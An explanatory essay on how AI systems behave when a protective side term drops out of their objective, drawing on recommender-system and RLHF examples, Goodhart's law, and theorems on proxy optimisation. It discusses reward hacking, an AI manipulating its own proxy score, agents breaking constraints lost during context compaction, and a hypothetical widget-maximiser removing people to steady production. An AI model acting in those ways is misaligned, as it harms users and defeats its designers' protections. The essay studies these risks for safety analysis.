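# What Happens When Protective Terms Drop Out of an AI System's Objective

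## What does it mean for an objective to lose a term?

Many AI systems are built to maximize a score, which is often the sum of several terms. Suppose the engineers of a video recommender, the program that picks which videos a platform shows each user, score every video on how many minutes people watch it and how they answer a short survey about whether the time did them any good. After launch, the system keeps adjusting itself as data comes in. Partway through, the survey answers stop arriving, perhaps because an app update broke the form. The system still receives watch time data, so it keeps getting better at increasing watch time.

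A few terms make this easier to discuss. An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever raises a score, which here means the recommender together with the procedure that keeps adjusting it. Watch time is the proxy, P: a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want. The survey is a side term, S, a part of the score that protects something other than the main target. A weight, λ (the Greek letter lambda), sets how much a survey point counts against a minute of watching. The full objective is the whole sum:

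P + λS

The true value of an outcome is how good it is by the full objective, whether or not the optimiser still receives all of it. A side term that stops influencing the optimiser during a run is a lost term. (This has nothing to do with the "loss function" of machine learning, which is a number that training tries to make small.)

In an invented example, one video holds people for 12 minutes and earns 1 point out of 5 on the survey, while another holds them for 8 minutes and earns 4. With λ = 2, the first scores 12 + 2 × 1 = 14 and the second scores 8 + 2 × 4 = 16, so the system shows the second. Without the survey, the scores are 12 and 8, so it shows the first. This change raises measured watch time by four minutes but lowers true value by two points.

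The broken feed is hypothetical, but its scoring method is common. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical item score as a weighted combination of predicted user reactions and many other signals. YouTube explained in 2021 that it counts watch time as "valued" only when viewers rate the video four or five stars in a survey, and its *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the inputs. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The main part learns from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, and two weighted parts learn from a one-question survey. The terms are errors to minimise, so the signs are reversed, but it is the same kind of sum.

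The opening case is a little oversimplified. These surveys ask whether people liked a video, not whether it improved their long-term wellbeing, which Stray and colleagues regard as an open problem for recommenders. They also point out that most metrics are proxies for what people care about, so "true value" is accurate only to the extent that the designers' formula captures what people care about.

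Watch time and survey satisfaction don't always conflict. When Li and colleagues tested their system on live traffic for a week, watch time rose by about half a percent and satisfied survey answers rose too. If both measures ranked every video the same, dropping the survey would make no difference. It matters when the rankings differ, and two measures can sometimes differ a lot. When YouTube first added watch time to a system that had relied on clicks, views immediately fell by 20%.

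The same sum appears in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward that rates the attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

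No thermometer can rate a chatbot's answer, so developers collect human judgements about which answers are better and train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Its score is the proxy. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) The objective becomes

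expected reward − β × KL divergence

which is P + λS again, with β as the weight and the divergence, given a minus sign, as the side term. A large β holds the model close to where it began, and a small one lets it go further for the sake of reward.

### Four ways to lose a term

The simplest way for an objective to lose a term is deletion. Someone removes λS from the formula or sets λ to zero, and the system then optimises only P. If a company drops the survey because it no longer wants to trade watch time for wellbeing, the full objective has changed too, and the system is doing what its owners want, whatever users think of it. If an engineer drops the survey by mistake in a configuration file, only the formula has changed, and the owners still want what they wanted before.

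A term can also stay in the formula but stop mattering because another term has grown. If each minute of watching counts double in the example above, and the survey and its weight stay the same, the first video scores 24 + 2 = 26 and the second scores 16 + 8 = 24. The first video wins, as it would if the survey term were removed.

A large volume of other data can have a similar effect. At Kuaishou, the survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues warn that behavioural data easily overwhelms such a sparse signal, and they gave the survey its own set of adjustable parameters to prevent this. Adding a new term can also weaken an existing one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a period of flattery in ChatGPT partly to a new reward based on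 users' thumbs-up ratings, which the company believes helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. In cases like these, the designers' goals usually haven't changed. The optimiser still receives every reading, so a check for missing data would find nothing wrong.

The recommender in the opening case loses its term because the monitor stops reporting. A monitor is the person, sensor or program that supplies the reading for a term. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning with a monitor between the environment and the learner. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor either passes on the true reward or returns a symbol meaning "unobserved". In the paper's example, a human supervisor walks away and the learner gets no more rewards, "yet, the task has not changed",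 since the supervisor would still give the same ones if present. The paper lists mundane reasons a reward may go unobserved, such as people running short of time, hardware failing, and rewards that nobody can collect once a system is in use.

Their special symbol matters because an unobserved value is not the same as a zero. A program that cannot mark a value as unobserved has to fill in a number. If it enters zero for both videos, the scores are 12 and 8. If it enters the old survey average, say 3, for both, the scores are 18 and 14. The first video ranks first either way, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their order. A dashboard might therefore show a healthy average survey score of 3 even though the survey has no influence on the ranking.

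Some platforms have a better substitute. YouTube trains a model to predict how each viewer would answer the survey, and it keeps some real answers out of the training to check the predictions. Such a model would let the side term keep separating good videos from bad ones for a while after survey answers stopped coming in. But there would be no new answers to check it against, and Stray and colleagues insist that such predictions are proxies that need constant comparison with real responses.

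Finally, some systems follow written instructions instead of a formula. An AI agent here means a language model that works through a task in many steps. Its user may tell it both what to do and what to leave alone. An instruction about what to leave alone is a side constraint, which serves the same purpose as a side term but has no number attached.

The model can follow only the instructions in the text it currently has. On long tasks, the surrounding software may replace a long working history with a shorter summary, which Lambert and others call compaction. If the summary omits the constraint, the model receives the same task without it. The user has changed nothing and may well assume the constraint still holds. P + λS is only an analogy for this case, because nobody is computing a sum, and experiments are needed to measure how often agents then break the missing instruction.

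### Losing a term and never having had it

Much of the theory of incomplete objectives concerns things that designers left out from the start. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also uses a recommender as an example. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the paper models by capping the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. When the system optimizes this objective from a chronological or random ranking, true value rises for a time, levels off and then falls. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an objective with any such omission eventually does more harm than good.

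Now suppose the same system has all four terms and has settled at its best point, which is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Removing diversity and wellbeing from the objective moves the best point to about 7.1 on revenue, 7.1 on engagement quality and zero on the other two. As the system moves there, its measured score rises from 10 to 14.1 while true value falls from 20 to 14.1. The system that never had the two terms raised true value for a while before lowering it, but this one starts where true value is highest, so any change lowers it.

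A system that loses a term is also more capable when the trouble starts than one that never had it. Lambert's thermostat performs badly at first, and so would a recommender that lacked a wellbeing term from its first day, which gives people time to notice. Training on human feedback starts from a language model that is already very capable, so if a side term drops out at that stage, a competent optimiser pursues the remaining objective from the first step.

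People have got used to the system behaving well and may have stopped watching it closely. Formal checks can also miss a lost term. Stray and colleagues describe numeric "guardrails", limits on how far a protected metric may fall when a team changes the product. Such a guardrail catches a drop in a survey score, but it may not catch a score that has stopped arriving unless somebody thought to treat missing data as a failure.

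However, a system that once had a wellbeing term still has resources that are missing when the designer never measured wellbeing: old survey answers, possibly a trained predictor, and behaviour it learned while the term was active. These could keep its behaviour from changing for some time, and engineers can use them to rebuild the term.

### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation of why a lone proxy goes wrong is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains roughly as follows.

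- **Regressional:** the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so picking the top scorers means picking some noise as well, as when a coach chooses basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** hard optimisation pushes into unusual territory, where the correlation that held in ordinary cases breaks down.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal went together without the one producing the other, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
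- **Adversarial:** some agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

All four mechanisms can apply once a term has gone, because P is now a proxy for P + λS. The extremal mechanism is probably the closest fit. The survey term kept the recommender among videos where long viewing and viewer satisfaction mostly went together, and nothing keeps it there once that term is removed.

The causal mechanism is easier to miss. The platform's records may show that watch time correlates with satisfaction, but those records date from a period when the survey was screening out videos that people regretted watching. The side term caused part of the correlation, so the correlation is poor evidence that optimizing watch time alone would keep people satisfied.

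Regressional error was already present, and it grows as the score carries less information about the goal. Adversarial error requires someone or something to manipulate the score. On a video platform, that could be creators who learn to hold viewers without pleasing them, or the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left manipulation by the AI system out of its experiments on the grounds that the models were too weak for such strategies. That judgement does not apply to the far stronger models of 2026.

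How bad the result is depends on which term is missing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the law is weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the very highest scorers, higher scores go with worse outcomes. When P replaces P + λS, the discrepancy is exactly −λS. This fits the model only loosely, since S is itself part of the goal, but it suggests checking how low any side term can go. A survey that runs from 1 to 5 with a weight of 2 can hide at most 8 points of damage per video, while a term that guards against rare disasters has no such low limit.

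Demski and Garrabrant add that as optimisation gets stronger, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Someone who gradually strengthens a system that optimises a bad proxy may therefore see the milder failures first and take them as a warning. But a system that loses a side term late in its run may already be optimising strongly enough for extremal failures, which often come with little or no warning.

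## Where does the optimiser go, and how soon does the harm show?

A system that has optimised P + λS for long enough settles at a balance, a point where no small change raises the total. Some small changes would still raise the proxy P, but each would lower the weighted side term λS by at least as much, so the system makes none of them. When the side term stops counting, those changes raise the objective, and the optimiser starts making them.

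### The first steps

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest. A longer arrow means a steeper rise. If the system has room to move in every direction, the gradient of the full objective at the balance is zero:

∇P + λ∇S = 0, and therefore ∇P = −λ∇S

So the gradients of P and S point in exactly opposite directions. Neural network training, like many other kinds of optimisation, takes small steps along the gradient of its objective. Once S has been removed, that gradient is ∇P, and the direction that raises P fastest also lowers S fastest. This happens even if nothing in the new objective penalises S. While the objective included both terms, the optimiser made every small change that raised P without lowering S, so any gradual rise in P now lowers S.

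True value hardly changes at first, because a small step away from the balance changes P and λS by almost equal and opposite amounts. The net loss grows with the square of the distance, so the harm starts slowly and then accelerates.

For example, suppose a recommender has one adjustable number, x, which sets how strongly it favours long videos. Let P = x, S = −x²/2 and λ = 1. True value is then x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1.

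| x | Proxy | Side term | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the balance) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.605 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −4 |

Moving from 1 to 1.1 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers true value by only 0.005. Each whole step raises the proxy by one point, but true value falls by 0.5 from 1 to 2, by 1.5 from 2 to 3, and by 2.5 from 3 to 4. Because the proxy rises at the same rate throughout, it gives the optimiser no signal to slow down as the losses grow.

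A team that checks shortly after the term drops out will therefore see a healthy gain on the proxy and almost no change in overall value. The side term gives a much earlier warning, falling by 0.105 between x = 1 and x = 1.1, slightly more than the proxy rises. If someone deleted the term from the formula, or another term outweighed it, the team may still be receiving its readings, which would show the problem straight away. The team loses this most sensitive warning if the cause was a failed monitor.

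The slow start depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the system moves in small steps. The recommender that had to choose between a 12-minute and an 8-minute video lost two points of true value as soon as its survey was gone, because it had no option in between. A program that re-sorts a list or plans from scratch can also jump straight to the new best point.

The other assumption is that x can move in both directions from the optimum. Suppose P = x and λS = −3x, and x cannot go below zero. True value is −2x, so the full objective holds x at exactly zero. If the side term disappears, the optimiser raises x, and each unit lowers true value by two points from the first step. Penalties that work as prohibitions are similarly strong enough to keep some action at zero, so losing one does harm as soon as the action begins.

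### Losing the term before the balance

A run that has not yet reached the balance may improve for a while after losing its side term. In the x example, suppose S disappears at x = 0.2, where true value is 0.18. The optimiser keeps increasing x, and true value rises to 0.5 at x = 1. It then falls, dropping below 0.18 once x passes 1.8.

For part of that time, the damaged run does better than an intact one. The slope of the full objective is 1 − x, so an intact run slows down as it nears the balance, while a run on P alone keeps a slope of 1. If both start from 0.2 and follow their gradients, the damaged run reaches x = 1 when the intact one has only reached about 0.64. The damaged run then has a true value of 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the intact one. The intact run overtakes it once the damaged run passes roughly x = 1.27. A team that compared the two before then would choose the damaged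 version, even with a perfect measure of true value.

With many variables, the early effect depends on the sign of

|∇P|² + λ ∇P·∇S

which is the rate at which true value changes as the optimiser moves along ∇P. The second part measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If the sum is positive, losing S helps at first. At the balance it is zero. It can also be negative, for example when engineers have just raised λ and the system is still on its way back from too high an x. Losing the term then does harm at once.

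### Where it ends up

The proxy in the x example can rise forever, but real systems run into limits, which determine where they stop. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the outcome may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

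Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this happens. In their model, the world has L attributes, and its true value to people, U, rises with each one. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint function C that rises with every attribute and cannot exceed zero. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It moves gradually through possible states of the world and, given enough time, brings the proxy as close to its maximum as the limits allow. The paper's results about the end state hold from any starting point, so they also cover a system whose objective included every term until halfway through a run.

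By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a final point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its floor. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy measures. The proxy would rise, so the process had not reached its end.

This confirms Russell's remark for any system that fits the model, but it does little to show whether the outcome is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". For example, suppose there are two attributes, a and d, with true value U = a + d and the limit a + d ≤ 0. If the proxy drops d, the optimiser pushes d down to its floor and a up by the same amount. The gain in a exactly offsets the loss in d, so true value stays at zero, the best possible, however low the floor is.

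The paper's recommender example adds up four attributes but caps the sum of their squares at 100, so they can replace each other only in part. The sum of squares rises with each attribute only while that attribute is non-negative, so the example needs floors at zero to fit the model's assumptions. If the system starts balanced, with 5 on each attribute, and its objective then loses some terms, it ends up as follows.

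| Terms kept | Level of each kept attribute | Proxy before the move | Proxy at the end | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Three | 5.8 | 15 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Two | 7.1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| One | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Losing one of the four terms lowers the true value by 2.7 points. Losing a second lowers it by another 3.2, and losing a third by another 4.1, which still leaves half of it.

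As in the x example, the harm appears slowly at first. Suppose diversity and wellbeing drop out of the objective, and the system has moved to a point where revenue and engagement quality are at 6.4 and the other two are at 3.0. The proxy is then 12.8 and has made about two thirds of its eventual gain. True value is 18.8, so only about a fifth of the eventual harm has appeared. Someone who stopped the experiment there and extrapolated would badly underestimate the remaining harm.

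### When the damage has no limit

With its floors at zero, the recommender cannot do unlimited damage. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which a system can. It requires that, for every level of true value u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to something impossible or worse than u.

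If the condition holds, then for any u, optimising the proxy must end at u or worse once the floor is low enough. The proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Because the collection of states worth u or more is compact, one state in it scores highest on the proxy. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise a measured one, which raises the proxy. The new state is possible as long as the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The proxy's maximum is therefore higher than its value at any state worth u or more, so an optimiser that keeps approaching that maximum must eventually leave the collection.

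The proof makes no assumption about how the optimiser searches, so the result also applies to a gentler or cleverer method if it eventually reaches the same maximum.

The theorem's converse also holds. If the collection isn't compact for some u, then there is at least one incomplete proxy, and one route, along which the optimiser can push the proxy to its limit while true value keeps returning to u or better. Disaster is then no longer guaranteed, though an incomplete proxy may still lead to it.

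"No limit" here has a narrow meaning. For a given floor, the damage may well stop somewhere. The theorem's claim is that no level of damage is out of reach if the floor is low enough. A small example makes this concrete. Let

U = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−d), with a + d ≤ 0 and d ≥ −b

The best point is a = d = 0, where the true value is 0. If the objective no longer includes d, the optimiser lowers d to its floor of −b and raises a to b.

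| Floor of d | Proxy gained | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.63 | −1.1 |
| −3 | 0.95 | −18.1 |
| −5 | 0.99 | −146.4 |

The proxy in this example is 1 − e^(−a), which can never exceed 1. Lowering the floor from −3 to −5 lets the optimiser gain another 0.04 of proxy while losing 128 points of true value. An optimiser that compares only proxy scores makes this trade because it raises the proxy score, however slightly.

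Compactness is hard to check in practice, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more practical test, Proposition 1. It uses a quantity they call sensitivity, which is how much true value an attribute adds per unit of resources spent on it. The condition of Theorem 2 holds if:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually fades to zero;
- true value and resource use are both sums of separate contributions, one from each attribute;
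- every attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate.

The proof follows a straight line out from the starting state. The resources run out unless at least one attribute falls along the line. The attributes that rise add less and less true value per unit of resources, while those that fall are worth at least as much per unit as they were at the start. Past some point, each step loses more true value than it gains, by a margin that doesn't shrink, so true value falls without end.

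The exponential example meets all three conditions, but U = a + d fails the first because its sensitivities stay at 1. Diminishing returns make the difference between a harmless omission and one that does unlimited harm in these two cases. That is worrying for side terms like rest, privacy or clean air, where the first losses may do little harm and the last ones a great deal.

The model cannot predict which omitted attribute will suffer most along the way, since all of them reach their floors if the process converges. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) addresses that question using a 1991 result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The 2026 paper treats an AI system and its reward model as a case of the same problem. Engineers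 can inspect a reward model's structure, whereas an employer's private judgement can rarely be inspected. The paper uses this to derive an index that predicts, before release, which qualities a system will neglect and how badly relative to one another. A team that has just lost a term from its objective could use such an index to decide where to look first.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also argues that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as an agent gains tools. The number of qualities worth checking grows with the number of tool combinations, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. The argument assumes that combinations create new qualities to check at that rate, and some tools surely combine without creating any. But if the assumption is even roughly right, giving an agent new tools partway through a run can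 make its protections inadequate even though nobody has removed any.

### Can a shorter objective ever be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), set a stricter standard than low damage. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy is "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing what to do in each situation) in the opposite order from the true reward.

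Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the designers leave the kitchen out of the objective, the resulting proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more of the other two rooms gains at least one point and skipping the kitchen loses at most one. If they leave out both the bedroom and the kitchen, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth one point less. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an omission is fine if everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any single thing that remains.

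That test for a lost term stops working once the robot can act at random. Suppose again that only the kitchen is missing from the proxy. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else. Another cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy a higher score (1 versus 0.9), although its true reward is lower (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so its contour lines are straight, like those on a map of an evenly tilted field. If the contour lines of two rewards aren't parallel, they cross, and the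 wedge between them contains changes that raise one reward and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best, because the lines cross there too.

For P and P + λS, this means that dropping S is guaranteed to be safe only if S had no effect on the ranking, or in the trivial cases where one of the two objectives is constant.

The guarantee is easier to get when the system has a fixed, finite list of policies, because an unhackable proxy with a different ranking then always exists. For instance, the proxy might treat two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one above the other. But deleting a particular term may not produce such a proxy. To find out, someone would have to check the actual list of policies, which is far too long for a large system.

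The standard is also probably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no optimiser would ever find the policies it ranks wrongly. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could in theory solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. A proxy that failed to reward this would be hackable, but nobody would be worse off in practice. So their theorem rules out a general guarantee that losing a term is safe, but it doesn't establish how often the loss does harm or how much.

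### Lost terms that do little harm

The Zhuang–Hadfield-Menell model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, but some don't. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the economists' terms: two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. When the protected thing is a complement of the proxy, an optimiser that pursues only the proxy may still support the protected thing.

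Suppose a video platform optimises for watch time, with a side term for fast loading. Viewers who wait less tend to watch more, so optimising for watch time alone still favours fast loading. If the side term disappears, loading slows only to the speed that is best for watch time, which may still be fairly fast.

Side terms that protect something that doesn't compete with the proxy are probably a minority. Designers usually add a penalty because they have seen the proxy do damage or expect it to, so the variables in side terms are more likely to conflict with watch time than variables chosen at random. Even when an attribute doesn't conflict with the proxy directly, nothing maintains it once its term is gone, and if it needs upkeep, it competes with the proxy for the resources that upkeep uses.

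Past data in which the proxy and the side term rose together offers little reassurance, even if the side term did nothing to cause the correlation. In the x example, P and S both rise as x goes from −3 to 0, so records from that range would show them ranking every pair of points the same way. They start to conflict above zero, and at the balance they are exactly opposed. The optimiser starts from that balance, whatever the correlation over the whole history.

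Stronger selection can also turn the correlation between the proxy and the goal negative among the very highest scorers, if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that when such errors are somewhat rarer, the correlation fades to zero, and further optimisation is useless rather than harmful. So a correlation measured across ordinary cases is weak evidence of whether strong optimisation will help or harm.

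The cap on how far a side term can fall, which limited the survey's hidden damage to 8 points per video, is more dependable. When the system moves from the balance to the best point for P alone, the loss of true value is

λ × (fall in S) − (rise in P)

P cannot end up lower than it began, so the loss is at most λ times the distance from S's current level to its minimum. In the recommender that dropped diversity and wellbeing, that distance was 10 points, and the loss was 5.9 because P gained 4.1. An engineer can calculate this bound before anything goes wrong, without knowing the optimiser's strength or method.

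The weakness of this bound is that S is only a measurement. A satisfaction survey with a lowest answer of 1 out of 5 can't record a score below 1, but a viewer's life can keep getting worse after they would already answer 1. The bound limits only the loss of true value as the formula defines it, so what the designers hoped to protect may decline much further.

### How much can one missing value cost?

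Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a single omission could eliminate nearly everything of value. *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 2009, describes a hypothetical mind that has almost all of human morality but no dislike of boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind has a full account of the feelings that people enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

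Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) replies that examples like these show only that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They tell us little about the effects of small errors, which seem more likely in a system that learns from large amounts of data. In Grace's analogy, a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a model trained on many photographs almost never leaves it out. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a system that learns them from examples probably won't.

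This is a good reply to the claim that any imperfection in an AI system's values leads to disaster. It is much less reassuring when a term is lost, because that component goes to zero. The recommender may have learned an excellent model of what viewers find satisfying, but the model's accuracy no longer matters if an update disconnects it from the ranking. Similarly, the face generator would leave out noses if someone switched off the part that draws them, however good it was otherwise.

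The mathematics supports neither side in general on how much value is lost with the missing part, because the answer depends on how the attributes combine. When value is a sum, as in the recommender with floors at zero, other attributes make up for some of the loss, and omitting one term out of four lowered the total by less than a seventh. If the designers cared about the product of the four attributes instead, the balance would still be 5 on each, for a value of 625, but letting any one of them fall to zero would reduce the product to zero. Yudkowsky's boredom example has this second structure, since no amount of extra pleasure in the repeated moment makes up for the lack of variety.

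The main question is whether the remaining goods can substitute for the missing one. Other goods can plausibly make up for lost content diversity on a video platform, at least up to a point, but plausibly not for the absence of anyone conscious to enjoy the result, a case Yudkowsky also considers. Yudkowsky's examples also assume that the mind keeps optimising to the physical limit and that nobody corrects it. Without those assumptions, a missing value may be a serious fault that people have time to repair.

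### Weak optimisation

An optimiser that stops before reaching the end states above does much less harm. In the x example, a system that cannot push x above 1.2 loses only 0.02 of true value when its side term disappears. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, because it assumes that the optimiser eventually brings the proxy to its maximum.

Several writers have challenged Russell's remark along these lines. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system will push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty probably does discourage some drastic plans, but only those that might lower the system's score on the proxy. A recommender that maximises watch time and is unsure how viewers will react to an extreme change in the feed has a reason to hold back because watch time might fall, but not because wellbeing might. Its caution won't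 prevent a slow decline in wellbeing that poses no risk to watch time.

A more direct way to weaken optimisation is to give the system a modest target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and innovative ones 30, while dominating the world's widget industry produces 10,000. An AI that maximises widgets without limit has a reason to pursue world domination and beyond. One that aims for exactly 15 can apparently adopt the efficient methods and leave everything else alone.

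The trouble is that production varies by chance. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score then splits into two parts:

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Choosing the efficient methods satisfies the second part. The first part still rewards making production ever steadier, which the AI could do by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. Although the target is modest, the AI pushes the variance as low as it can. How far this goes depends on how much the AI can do, and an AI with few options would settle for a slightly steadier factory. The limit on the AI's ability therefore protects the other variables here more than the modest target does.

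Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build a newer theory around that limit. They drop the assumption that attributes compete for a budget and ask instead how much information a proxy carries about what its designers want. They study objectives that score outcomes, rather than ones that score each action directly, for example by how closely it imitates a person. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises almost any fixed objective of this kind tends to cause catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences.

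One definition of catastrophe compares an agent's results with those of two hypothetical agents. The first knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there. The second understands the world very well but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it is far worse because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid would cause a few minor problems at most by making random changes, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

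Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theory doesn't cover lost terms, but it suggests that a level of capability that was safe with P + λS may be too high for P alone, because removing the side term S usually leaves less of the designers' information in the objective.

A system's good behaviour while the side term works doesn't reveal how much harm it could do without the term. Suppose one system can push x only to 1.2 and another can push it to 4. While the side term works, both settle at x = 1, with a true value of 0.5, and no test of their ordinary behaviour can distinguish them. If the term disappears, the true value falls by 0.02 for the first system and by 4.5 for the second.

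## What happens in training when a penalty is weakened or removed?

In theory, a system that optimises a proxy alone may improve for a while before it does harm. Researchers can test this in training by setting a penalty's weight to any value and measuring the result. Nearly all of their experiments compare separate runs, each with its weight fixed from the first step. They are therefore better evidence of where a system ends up without a side term than of what happens just after it loses one.

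### Turning up the pressure

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often proxy rewards go wrong in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In each world, they drew a true reward at random, then drew a second and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

The researchers varied the optimisation pressure by adding a bonus for acting randomly. As the bonus shrinks, the agent pursues the proxy harder. This is P + λS with λ lowered in steps, except that the side term here has no value of its own, and the researchers solved each step from scratch instead of continuing from the previous one.

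In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose with the pressure, peaked and then fell. This suggests that the pattern is fairly common but far from inevitable. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled worlds and rewards, though, so it isn't a failure rate for proxies that engineers design.

In the geometric explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in the same space.

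A walk across a field works in a similar way. Suppose someone wants to get as far east as possible but follows an arrow that points 30° east of north. Every 10 metres along the arrow takes them 5 metres further east. Then they reach a wall that runs 30° west of north. Every 10 metres along the wall still takes them 5 metres in the arrow's direction, but also 5 metres back to the west.

The walls represent limits on what the agent can do. For example, it can't take an action less than 0% of the time. Each new wall reduces the proxy's gain per step and makes the true reward more likely to fall.

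Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a rule for when to stop optimising, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. Optimisation should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in open space. For the walker, θ is 60° and sin θ is about 0.87, so the threshold is 8.7 metres of progress per 10 metres walked. The walker stops at the wall, the easternmost point on this path, because progress per 10 metres walked drops there from 10 metres to 5.

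The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It lost this much because it stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most candidates would still be rising.

If the best policy for P + λS is unique and θ is at least the angle between P and P + λS, the theorem behind the rule implies that any move away from that policy gains too little proxy reward to pass the threshold. Under the rule, a system that has reached that policy and then loses S should therefore stop optimising at once.

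Applying the rule to a large model would be difficult. Even in these small worlds, the researchers had to approximate the solid, because the number of its corners grows exponentially with the number of situations. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ.

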